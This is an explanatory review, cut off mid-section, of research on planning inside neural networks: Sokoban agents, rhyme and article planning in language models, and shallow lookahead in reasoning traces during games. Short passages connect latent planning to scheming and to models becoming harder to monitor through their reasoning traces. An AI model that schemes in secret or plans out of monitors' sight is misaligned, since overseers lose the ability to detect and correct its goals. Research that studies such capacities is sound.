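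The agent in *An investigation of model-free planning* is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that passes its activations on to the next step as a memory. The memory is a stack of grids with one cell per square of the board. Each cell exchanges information with its neighbours and receives a summary of the whole grid. The version most researchers study has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

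DRC learned by trial and error, without a model of the game, and solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. An agent that used a learned model to imagine future steps solved 84%. When DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance dropped by only 3.5%. With up to ten extra steps of computation before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

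Bush and colleagues checked whether this behaviour came from planning in their stricter sense. Their method is to probe the network for parts of a plan, watch the plan form, and change it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read only the agent's activations for that square were far more accurate than probes that read the board. Drawn as arrows on the level, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

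The researchers then watched these arrows appear during the first few steps of a level. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the arrows first formed a direct route that could not work, and then a longer one replaced it. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows became steadily more accurate predictions of what it later did.

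This resembles *bidirectional search*, which works from the start and the goal at the same time and stops when the two halves meet. If every push offers three options, a forward search of ten pushes may examine 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, while two searches of five pushes each examine at most 2 × 3⁵, or 486, in total. Chess programs can't easily search this way because a chess game can end in so many different positions, but in Sokoban the targets are visible from the beginning.

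For the third step, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path to a target. The agent normally takes the shorter path. The researchers added the probe's weights to the agent's activations to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long path as planned. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level using the long path. As a control, they repeated the test with random numbers of similar size.

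| Layer changed | Agent takes long walk | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers had marked only the beginning of the long route, but the agent's later steps also followed the new plan. Bush and colleagues also tested 50 successive versions of the network from training and found that the plan and the benefit from extra time emerged together. Versions whose plans could be decoded more clearly with the probes also gained more from five steps of extra time.

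### What the extra time is for

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Since a typical level in the standard set takes about 30 steps, the stored plan can cover a whole solution.

They also found why extra time helps. The DRC agent solved some levels only when it had six extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, taking an available reward before its plan was complete. This could make the rest of the level impossible. With the extra steps, it waited and solved the level. The agent in the orchard example makes the same kind of mistake when it picks berries.

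Early in a level, the trained agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar moments outside them. Giving the agent six penalty-free thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers instead paused the agent for as long as a circle would have taken, it followed the same path as it had after circling for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the agent more time to compute.

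The agent can also replan after a disturbance. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it onto a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues show examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the agent adapts its plan. We would expect this from long-horizon pursuit, because the agent keeps working toward solving the level while its route changes. However, the goal never changes in these studies, so they don't show what the agent would do if the boxes suddenly had to go somewhere else.

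### How the network builds its plan

Probes show what a network's activations contain but not how the network computes them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels. In many channels, a high value on a square means a box or the agent should move in a certain direction from there. The researchers call the 59 channels that hold the plan *path channels*.

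The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. On each pass, learned weights extend these marks by about one square, either in the same direction or, less strongly, around a corner. Some weights extend a route forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If two routes lead away from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

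Some channels hold only moves that are due within about ten steps, while others hold later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, then moves it to a short-term channel.

To test how much the agent depends on this memory, the researchers erased the stored values in the path channels at each step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies heavily on carrying its plan forward, since an agent that merely repeated a short calculation at every step should have lost little of its ability.

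The findings also bear on a disagreement about whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan. The later study found two routes active side by side and a mechanism that selects between them. When the researchers removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active.

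In the DRC network, routes grow at a limited speed, so a shorter route usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network also spreads positive and negative values back along a route, which has much in common with value backup. But a game engine's search would add up the penalties for each route and prefer the one with the lower total, whereas the DRC network keeps no such total.

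This also shows how a trained agent can do the task it is rewarded for without representing the reward exactly. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network an existing example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They consider the difference between this goal and the training reward harmless here. Whether the label fits depends on how much is required for something to count as a goal, since the network has a fixed procedure for connecting boxes to targets and no evident way of adopting another aim.

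The mechanism works only over limited distances. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced the part of the network that fitted only the training size, so it could play on larger boards. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16 and above, however long it had to think. In the later study, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. The limit apparently arose because routes faded as they grew longer, which more thinking time could not fix.

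### Small worlds with fixed rules

One objection is that chess and Sokoban are unusually easy places to learn planning. The whole board is visible, the rules never change and a move always has the same result, so a plan needs changing only if it was wrong to begin with or an opponent does something unexpected. The networks' structure also matches the board. Leela has a list of activations for every square, and DRC's memory is laid out the same way as the board, so either network can represent a plan by marking squares. A task such as organising a conference has no fixed spatial layout that a network could use in this way.

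The design of the network matters. In the original Sokoban experiments, a recurrent network without the grid layout solved only 74% of the levels. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network of a different design that has no memory between steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism in four other DRC networks that they trained separately, so the result is not an accident of one training run. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

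Good results in these games may also require less planning than people assume. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) studies MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of a game and searches with it. The paper varies how the agent uses search in eight tasks, including Sokoban, two Atari games and Go on a small board. Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. An agent that searched throughout training but not at all afterwards kept about 90% of the full agent's performance. Search during the final test made a large difference in only two tasks, Go and controlling a swinging two-part arm.

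Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning, even those that seem to. Their result also explains how a network can play well without planning when it chooses a move, because search during training has already improved its judgement. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a network plans internally, which makes evidence from inside the network more important.

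The findings still hold despite the objection, but they apply less widely. Leela and DRC show that ordinary training can produce internal look-ahead that researchers did not build in, and that this look-ahead can affect what a network does, but they do not show how common this is. Both networks also received the full game state at every step. When important facts are hidden, an agent has to plan for several possible situations at once, and a set of arrows on a single map would not be enough.

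## Do language models plan words ahead?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it outputs only a probability for every token that could come next, but its internal activity can already represent a word that it will write ten tokens later, much as the Sokoban network's activity represents later pushes.

Attention heads in a language model copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, as Leela's do between squares, so a computation at one token can help with a prediction further on. Training encourages this. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, treat the network as if it had a separate copy of its weights, θᵢ, at each position i. If ℓⱼ is the error of the prediction at position j, training adjusts the weights according to

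$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, and the terms with j > i change the computation at position i to improve later predictions. Training on next-token prediction therefore doesn't optimize the computation at each position only for the immediate prediction.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why activations might contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps with the next token happens to help later as well. To separate the two, they trained some networks without the terms for j > i. In an artificial task, networks read a series of random numbers and sometimes had to output a sum calculated from the previous ten, which is much easier if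 each number has been processed on arrival. The error was below 0.1 with ordinary training and about 1 or higher without those terms, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

On ordinary text, small networks the size of GPT-2 performed only slightly worse after the same change, which suggests breadcrumbs. The drop in performance grew with model size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

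### Two conditions for latent planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define *latent planning* in terms of a model's internal representation of a future word or concept. The representation must cause the model to write that word or concept later (*forward planning*) and to write a lead-up that makes it fit (*backward planning*).

These conditions are stricter than the test in much of the earlier work, which checked whether a probe could predict a later word. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could easily predict the distant output of a model that always writes the same token, or one that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though neither model needs to plan.

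To count as planning, a representation of a later word must shape the words leading up to it as well as cause the later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not shape the word in between.

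Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an earlier probing experiment in which models had to continue a story by introducing an animal. A probe could often predict which of four animals would appear from the activations at the prompt's last token. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The words leading up to the animal, such as "a small, curious fox", would also have suited many other animals. The information the probe found therefore had little influence on the outcome, although the model still had access to the rest of the original prompt and may have stored a choice elsewhere.

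### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

English articles provide a simple test of backward planning, because a model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct article was "an" in 105 of them. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got over 80% of the "an" cases right, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

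To see how, the researchers used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's computation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. In the example, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that make "an" more likely. Switching off such planning features made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", probably because "a" is the model's default.

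When the researchers held all other features fixed, so that the "accountant" feature could only affect "an" directly, its effect was much weaker. This suggests that the effect does not come mainly from a direct association between two words that often occur together. It is also less plausible that a model stores the whole phrase as one long word, as it might with "an accountant", in the second task, where five dogs are present, four leave, and the model has to write "there is 1" rather than "there are 1". Small models often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had worked out the number but had not used it in time to choose the verb. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", produced little evidence of planning at any model size.

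Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning appears late because it is hard to learn and training puts little pressure on the model to do it. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of an existing text, so a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

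### Planning a rhyme

The article comes immediately before the noun, so this planning reaches only one word beyond the next. Rhymes can test planning over a longer span. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the researchers found features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the ending, but changing them at other tokens had no effect.

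When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the words before the rhyme changed too. The model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a chosen word at the line break made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases.

This is the clearest case of a model meeting both conditions over a whole line. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether their tools had missed these features in the other poems or whether the model sometimes does not plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the study because the model is proprietary.

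Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a newer method that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The translations show the larger Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Like a probe's reading, a translation does not establish that the model uses the information.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3 models. They asked the models to complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line.

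The researchers then weakened the features for that sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the new line and checked whether the remaining words led to the new rhyme more reliably than those of the original line did. The words before the rhyme had changed, but they did not make the new rhyme more likely.

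In a few couplets, the larger models prepared for a specific word, for example by writing "in the" before "night". This planning covered a short phrase, not a whole line.

### Evidence from more models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines that end in a target rhyme, such as "pain", and subtracted the average for lines that end in another rhyme, such as "sick". When they added the difference at the last word of a new first line, most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme correctly.

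To check for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the second line had been written to lead up to its rhyme, the model should find a word that fits the rhyme even without knowing that the text was a poem. All models did so more often than chance. The result was similar for lines that the researchers had steered towards a different rhyme, where the topic of the first line did not point to the rhyming word. For unsteered lines, a shared topic could explain some of the result, since a first line about night may lead to a second line about darkness, which then suggests "light".

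The method also worked on questions. When the researchers steered models from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart", all 23 wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning begins at around 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen put reliable planning at 14 billion. The estimates differ partly because the studies measured planning differently. A model can choose the right article more often and still choose the wrong one in most hard cases. Similarly, a model may write a line that makes its rhyme slightly more likely without building the line around that rhyme.

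Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores information about its rhyme. Using probes, they could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then used activation patching on pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". After patching, a model that had read the "fright" line wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

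The table shows how often patching all layers at one token produced the other line's rhyme. Each figure is based on 100 completions from only five pairs of lines.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the information it had stored at the line break. In the other models, information that a probe could read there had almost no effect on the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen had warned that a model may not use information that can be decoded from it. Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3 27B to five attention heads around layer 30, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. When they patched only this path, the model produced the other rhyme in 57% of completions, close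 to the 63% from replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer.

Patching the last word gives weaker evidence of planning because it has nearly the same effect as changing the first line. The model may form a plan from the altered word at once, or it may look back at the word only when it needs a rhyme. Patching the line break gives stronger evidence because the line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme stored there means the model has already begun to prepare.

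### The dispute over small models

Jacopin tested whether the Claude result holds in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no plan at the line break in any of the tests. Features related to the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than in the middle of a line.

Jacopin then injected a word at the line break and let the models write the next line, collecting 8,640 lines across all conditions. The injection strongly affected the start of the new line but hardly changed its rhyme. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. More lines ended in the injected word's rhyme family with the injection (38) than without it (21). But when Jacopin left out lines that ended in the injected word itself, the figures were 23 with the injection and 17 without, a difference that could easily be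 due to chance. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected "around" and still ends in the poem's original rhyme.

These tests could miss a plan, because Jacopin identified features by the words they promote. He avoided this problem in a final test by patching activations between pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Replacing all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The test was large enough to detect a change in 1.4% of lines.

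Jacopin considers three possible explanations. One is a size threshold. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size. But architecture or training must matter as well, because Llama-3.1 70B made almost no use of the line break in Ma and Rui's tests, whereas Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from there in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B.

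It is also possible that the models do plan but the tools did not detect it. The patching test makes an undetected plan at the line break unlikely, at least in Gemma 2 2B, the only model that rhymed well enough for the test. It does not rule out a plan stored at the last word of the previous line, where Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested. So some of the disagreement may be about where models store the rhyme.

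The simplest explanation is that small models improvise, choosing the rhyme only when they have to write it. An earlier version of Jacopin's paper stated this as a finding, but after criticism from reviewers, Jacopin now treats it as an inference from the failure to find a plan. Maar and colleagues' fill-in test is some evidence against pure improvisation, because even the smallest models they tested wrote lines that slightly favoured the right rhyme. Small models may well choose most rhymes late and prepare for a few.

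### How far ahead the planning reaches

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. That is roughly the longest distance over which any of these studies has shown a model preparing for a particular word or sound. In ordinary, unrhymed text, Ma and Rui's probes could predict the next few tokens, but at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequency.

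How far ahead a model plans depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when small networks processed artificial grammar data, their computation was mainly useful for predicting the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, similar networks represented the second point on the route more strongly than the first, which suggests that they had worked on the later part of the path before writing the earlier part.

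Broader features of a text may be predictable from further ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and divided them into events, about 12 per story. Probes could use the activations at the end of one event to predict the kind of event, such as a change in a relationship, at least four events ahead. But this may not require a plan, because a story about a quarrel makes some later events more likely no matter who continues it. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on the text alone. The probes clearly outperformed these text-only predictors only for the next event.

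Models also don't seem to compute the result of a long calculation in advance. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models while they wrote out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. A probe for the final answer did little better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy rose above 90%. Xu and colleagues call this a myopic horizon. However, the probe tested only for an early answer and didn't test whether the model had planned the steps. A person adding up a column of figures knows exactly how they will get the total, even though they don't know what it is until the end.

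### From a rhyme to a goal

Planning a rhyme is weak evidence that a model would pursue a goal for days. The rhyme comes within a few words, while an agent on a long task may go through thousands of rounds of reading and acting. The planned word is also only something to write, and none of these experiments tested whether the model would work towards an outcome in the world, give something up for it or find another route when something blocked the first.

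A rhyme is also easy to keep track of because the word to match stays in the model's context. Jacopin found no stored plan for the line that began with "around", yet it still ended in the right rhyme, which the model could have produced by using the earlier text of the poem. An agent on a long task can similarly reread its instructions or notes. If those drop out of its context, the activations computed from them are lost too, so a latent plan is unlikely to survive on its own.

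For the same reason, an agent that lacks latent planning may still be able to pursue distant goals, since it may keep its plan in writing. Latent planning matters more for whether people can see the plan. Hanna and Ameisen connect it with *scheming*, in which a model secretly works towards goals of its own. Researchers have detected scheming by reading models' reasoning traces, and a model that could plan well without writing anything down would be harder to catch. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex latent planning in Qwen-3, but the models whose mechanisms they examined had at most 14 billion parameters, and the ability was still increasing with model size.

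## Do language models act on the lookahead they write out?

A language model can also look ahead in writing. Many models now produce a long *reasoning trace*, the text that comes before an answer or an action. When they play a game, the trace often follows possible moves and replies several steps ahead. But the model may choose its move for simpler reasons, and the steps furthest ahead may have little influence on the choice.

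Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* with four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game partly because models have probably seen much less of it than of chess in training, and so can rely less on memory.

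The researchers had 27 models play each other, with four games for each pair, for a total of 1,404 games. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the other proprietary models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 9,696 traces from the 14 entries with complete reasoning. These entries included DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and two settings of GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree containing only the moves that the trace explicitly considers. If a trace considers moves A and B, and mentions two possible replies to A but none to B, the tree has A and B at depth one and the two replies below A at depth two. As a check, a person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched exactly in 75% of them, and a typical mismatch involved a single move.

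The trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Models with larger trees won more games, and GPT-OSS-120B won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, with the same weights. The benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves. Among models that considered equally many, those that searched deeper did not win significantly more, though 14 entries are too few to rule out a small effect.

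### Three ways to use a search tree

The researchers next looked for the rule that best predicts a model's move from its own tree. Each rule starts with an evaluation h(s) of a position s. It adds points for the player's pieces near the centre and for the player's unblocked patterns of two, three and four pieces in a line, and subtracts points for the opponent's. The researchers fitted the weights of these features to each language model's choices.

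The *full-tree* rule is the minimax search that chess programs use, applied to the written tree:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the line ends at } s \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move,} \end{cases}$$

where s′ is any position that follows s in the tree. The *myopic* rule evaluates the position directly after each candidate move $s_i$ and ignores everything deeper:

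$$V(s_i) = h(s_i).$$

The *discounted* rule mixes the two. Where a line continues and the opponent is to move, it sets

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s'),$$

with a maximum in place of the minimum when the model is to move. Here γ is the weight of the deeper positions. With γ = 0 the rule is myopic, and with γ = 1 it uses the full tree. In each case, a softmax turns the values of the candidate moves into probabilities.

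Suppose move A leads to a position worth 4, but the trace includes a reply that lowers this to 1. Move B leads to a position worth 3, which a reply lowers to 2. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, while the full-tree rule gives B the same probability. The discounted rule scores the moves at 4 − 3γ and 3 − γ, so A scores higher if γ is below 0.5. Many such choices together show roughly how much weight the model gives to deeper positions.

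Llama-3.3-70B produced too few usable trees, but for each of the other 13 entries, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule. The myopic rule alone predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree rule alone. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Chen and colleagues also tested their method on artificial moves generated from each rule. For 12 of the 13 entries, it identified the correct rule in both cases.

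The result is a little weaker when the researchers evaluate positions by counting the pieces in every possible line of four instead of using the hand-picked patterns. The myopic rule still predicted better for every model, and γ was zero for ten of them. But γ was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example with moves A and B, a γ of 0.44 makes the two almost equal, so these three models may give deeper positions some weight.

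The full-tree rule may also be a poor fit for written trees. If a trace examines a reply to A but none to B, the rule evaluates A after the opponent has improved their position, but B before the opponent has moved. A can then look worse only because the trace examined it more closely. The evaluation partly corrects for this, because it can weight threats differently depending on who moves next. A model might also use deep lines in another way, such as only to reject moves that lose by force. The check with artificial moves can't rule this out, because it compares only the two rules.

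Even the myopic rule partly accounts for the future. If the opponent has three in a line and can complete the line next turn, the evaluation includes that threat without simulating the winning move. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats, relative to their own, won more games. Such an evaluation partly replaces deeper search, as a good leaf value does.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

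A rule that predicts a model's moves may not describe what causes them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning traces of three models. Another language model first labelled each paragraph with its candidate move and the depth of the moves simulated in it. The researchers then cut some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the original model and made it choose a move without further reasoning. They always cut the paragraphs that stated the final decision, so that the model couldn't just copy the answer.

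The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move.

| Text removed or restored | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole branch of the chosen move removed | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Largest branch of a rejected move removed | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Chosen branch removed, first-step paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored as well | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

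Deleting the trace's discussion of the chosen move often led the models to choose a different one, so the trace does affect the move. The models still kept their original move in 40% to 68% of cases, so the board and the remaining text were often enough to produce the same choice. Restoring only the first-step paragraphs brought back nearly all the original moves, so the researchers conclude that the deeper lines have a negligible effect.

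However, a first-step paragraph may contain a conclusion that the model drew from deeper ones. The researchers restored a paragraph if the only moves it simulated were the model's own first moves. A paragraph stating that a certain square is best because the opponent can't stop the attack would qualify, even if it summed up five plies of analysis. The experiment therefore shows that models rarely need the deeper lines when they choose a move, but writing those lines may still have influenced the conclusion.

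The fitted rules are some evidence against this possibility. If conclusions from deep lines regularly decided the moves, the full-tree rule should have predicted those moves better than it did. This argument assumes that the full-tree rule fairly models how deep lines would influence a choice, which is uncertain for such uneven trees.

The test in the last row of the table is also limited, because the researchers restored only paragraphs in which every simulated move was an opponent's reply. Under the procedure they describe, a paragraph that follows a line through a move, a reply and a counter-move stayed out because it contains several depths. The row above gives stronger evidence, since all such paragraphs were missing and at most 4.5% of moves changed.

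This evidence all comes from one game and from open models that are at least about a year old. Four-in-a-row has many threats that are visible on the board, so a player can do fairly well with shallow evaluation. The same models might make more use of deep lines in a task where the first step gives little information.

### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimated that people playing the same game plan 4 to 6 plies ahead. People don't write out their search tree, so the researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves and took the length of the line the program rated best as that person's planning depth.

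This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.78 plies in the language models' traces. It comes from the players' moves rather than their reported thoughts, which suggested lower numbers. The fitted program also adds noise at every step, so it plans the later moves in a line only loosely. It often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and the estimates fell when the researchers added a rule for stopping early. The count for language models leaves out any computation they don't write down, such as latent planning.

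Changes within the same group of people are more informative. Thirty participants played five sessions each, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns on the board. On these figures, attention to patterns matters at least as much as deep search, although Chen and colleagues describe human skill in this game as mainly a matter of deep search. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

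Beginners may be a fairer comparison for a model with little exposure to the game. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play each other at board games that were mostly new to them. A program that looks one step ahead predicted their moves better than an expert program that searches about five steps deep. It also accounted for the largest share of moves in 37 of the 41 games. Towards the end of a game, programs that search deeper predicted moves about as well as the one-step program.

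By that standard, the language models choose much as human beginners do. Unlike beginners, they also write out deeper lines, which seem to have little effect on their choices. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models keep doing this because extra text carries no penalty for them, while people have a reason to save effort.

People also adjust how far they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles that required planning depths from one to eight. For each type of puzzle, the program that best matched people's first attempts had the smallest planning depth sufficient to solve it. Measuring how far a person plans in one game therefore doesn't establish their general limit, and the same caution applies to language models.

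### Newer models and other games

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests part of this question with a hider-and-seeker game in which models state what they expect the opponent to do before they act. Without special training, Qwen2.5-7B often failed to use its own prediction when it played seeker. Its stated best action was consistent with its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, compared with 959 of 1,000 when it played hider. In a small pilot with the much newer GPT-5.4, the chosen action was a best response to the stated prediction in all 162 valid outputs.

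GPT-5.4 is therefore more consistent, at least over a single step. But a model could choose an action first and then write a prediction to match it, and *Beyond Successful Play* points out that consistency doesn't show that the prediction caused the action. Testing whether it did would require changing the prediction and seeing whether the action changes.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured a model's probability of choosing the best action, before and after it reasoned. Its opponents followed fixed rules standard in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect in every round.

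| Opponent's rule | Best action before reasoning | Best action after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 34% | 94% |
| Act at random | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect | 41% | 88% |
| Copy the other player's last action (tit-for-tat) | 71% | 35% |

The written reasoning had a large effect and usually improved the choice. It made the choice worse against tit-for-tat, where defecting brings a gain now and a punishment in the next round. This may be because the model gives too little weight to later rounds. But in one game that the paper examines closely, the model nearly identified its opponent as tit-for-tat and then dropped the idea, so a wrong belief about the opponent could also explain the result.

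A model trained to reason before it moves can learn to choose better moves without learning to look ahead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that are tiny by current standards (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to write their reasoning and then choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. After training, the models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0.4% to 8.0% for untrained models using the same answer format. Training strengthened the models' internal representations of information already stated in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed. Their representations of strategic ideas, such as a fork, which creates two threats at once, remained weak.

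Traces may also reveal less as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A search tree taken from such a model's trace could miss most of the model's lookahead.

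### Adding search from outside

If language models can write deep lines but fail to pass values back from them, a separate program could pass the values back instead. Wang and colleagues, who proved that the loss from a greedy policy has no upper limit, built such a program and tested it on question answering. Their agents started at something named in the question and followed links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which a film might be linked to its director, until they reached an answer. Every graph contained a valid path, so no failure was due to missing facts.

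The researchers compared four ways to choose the next link:

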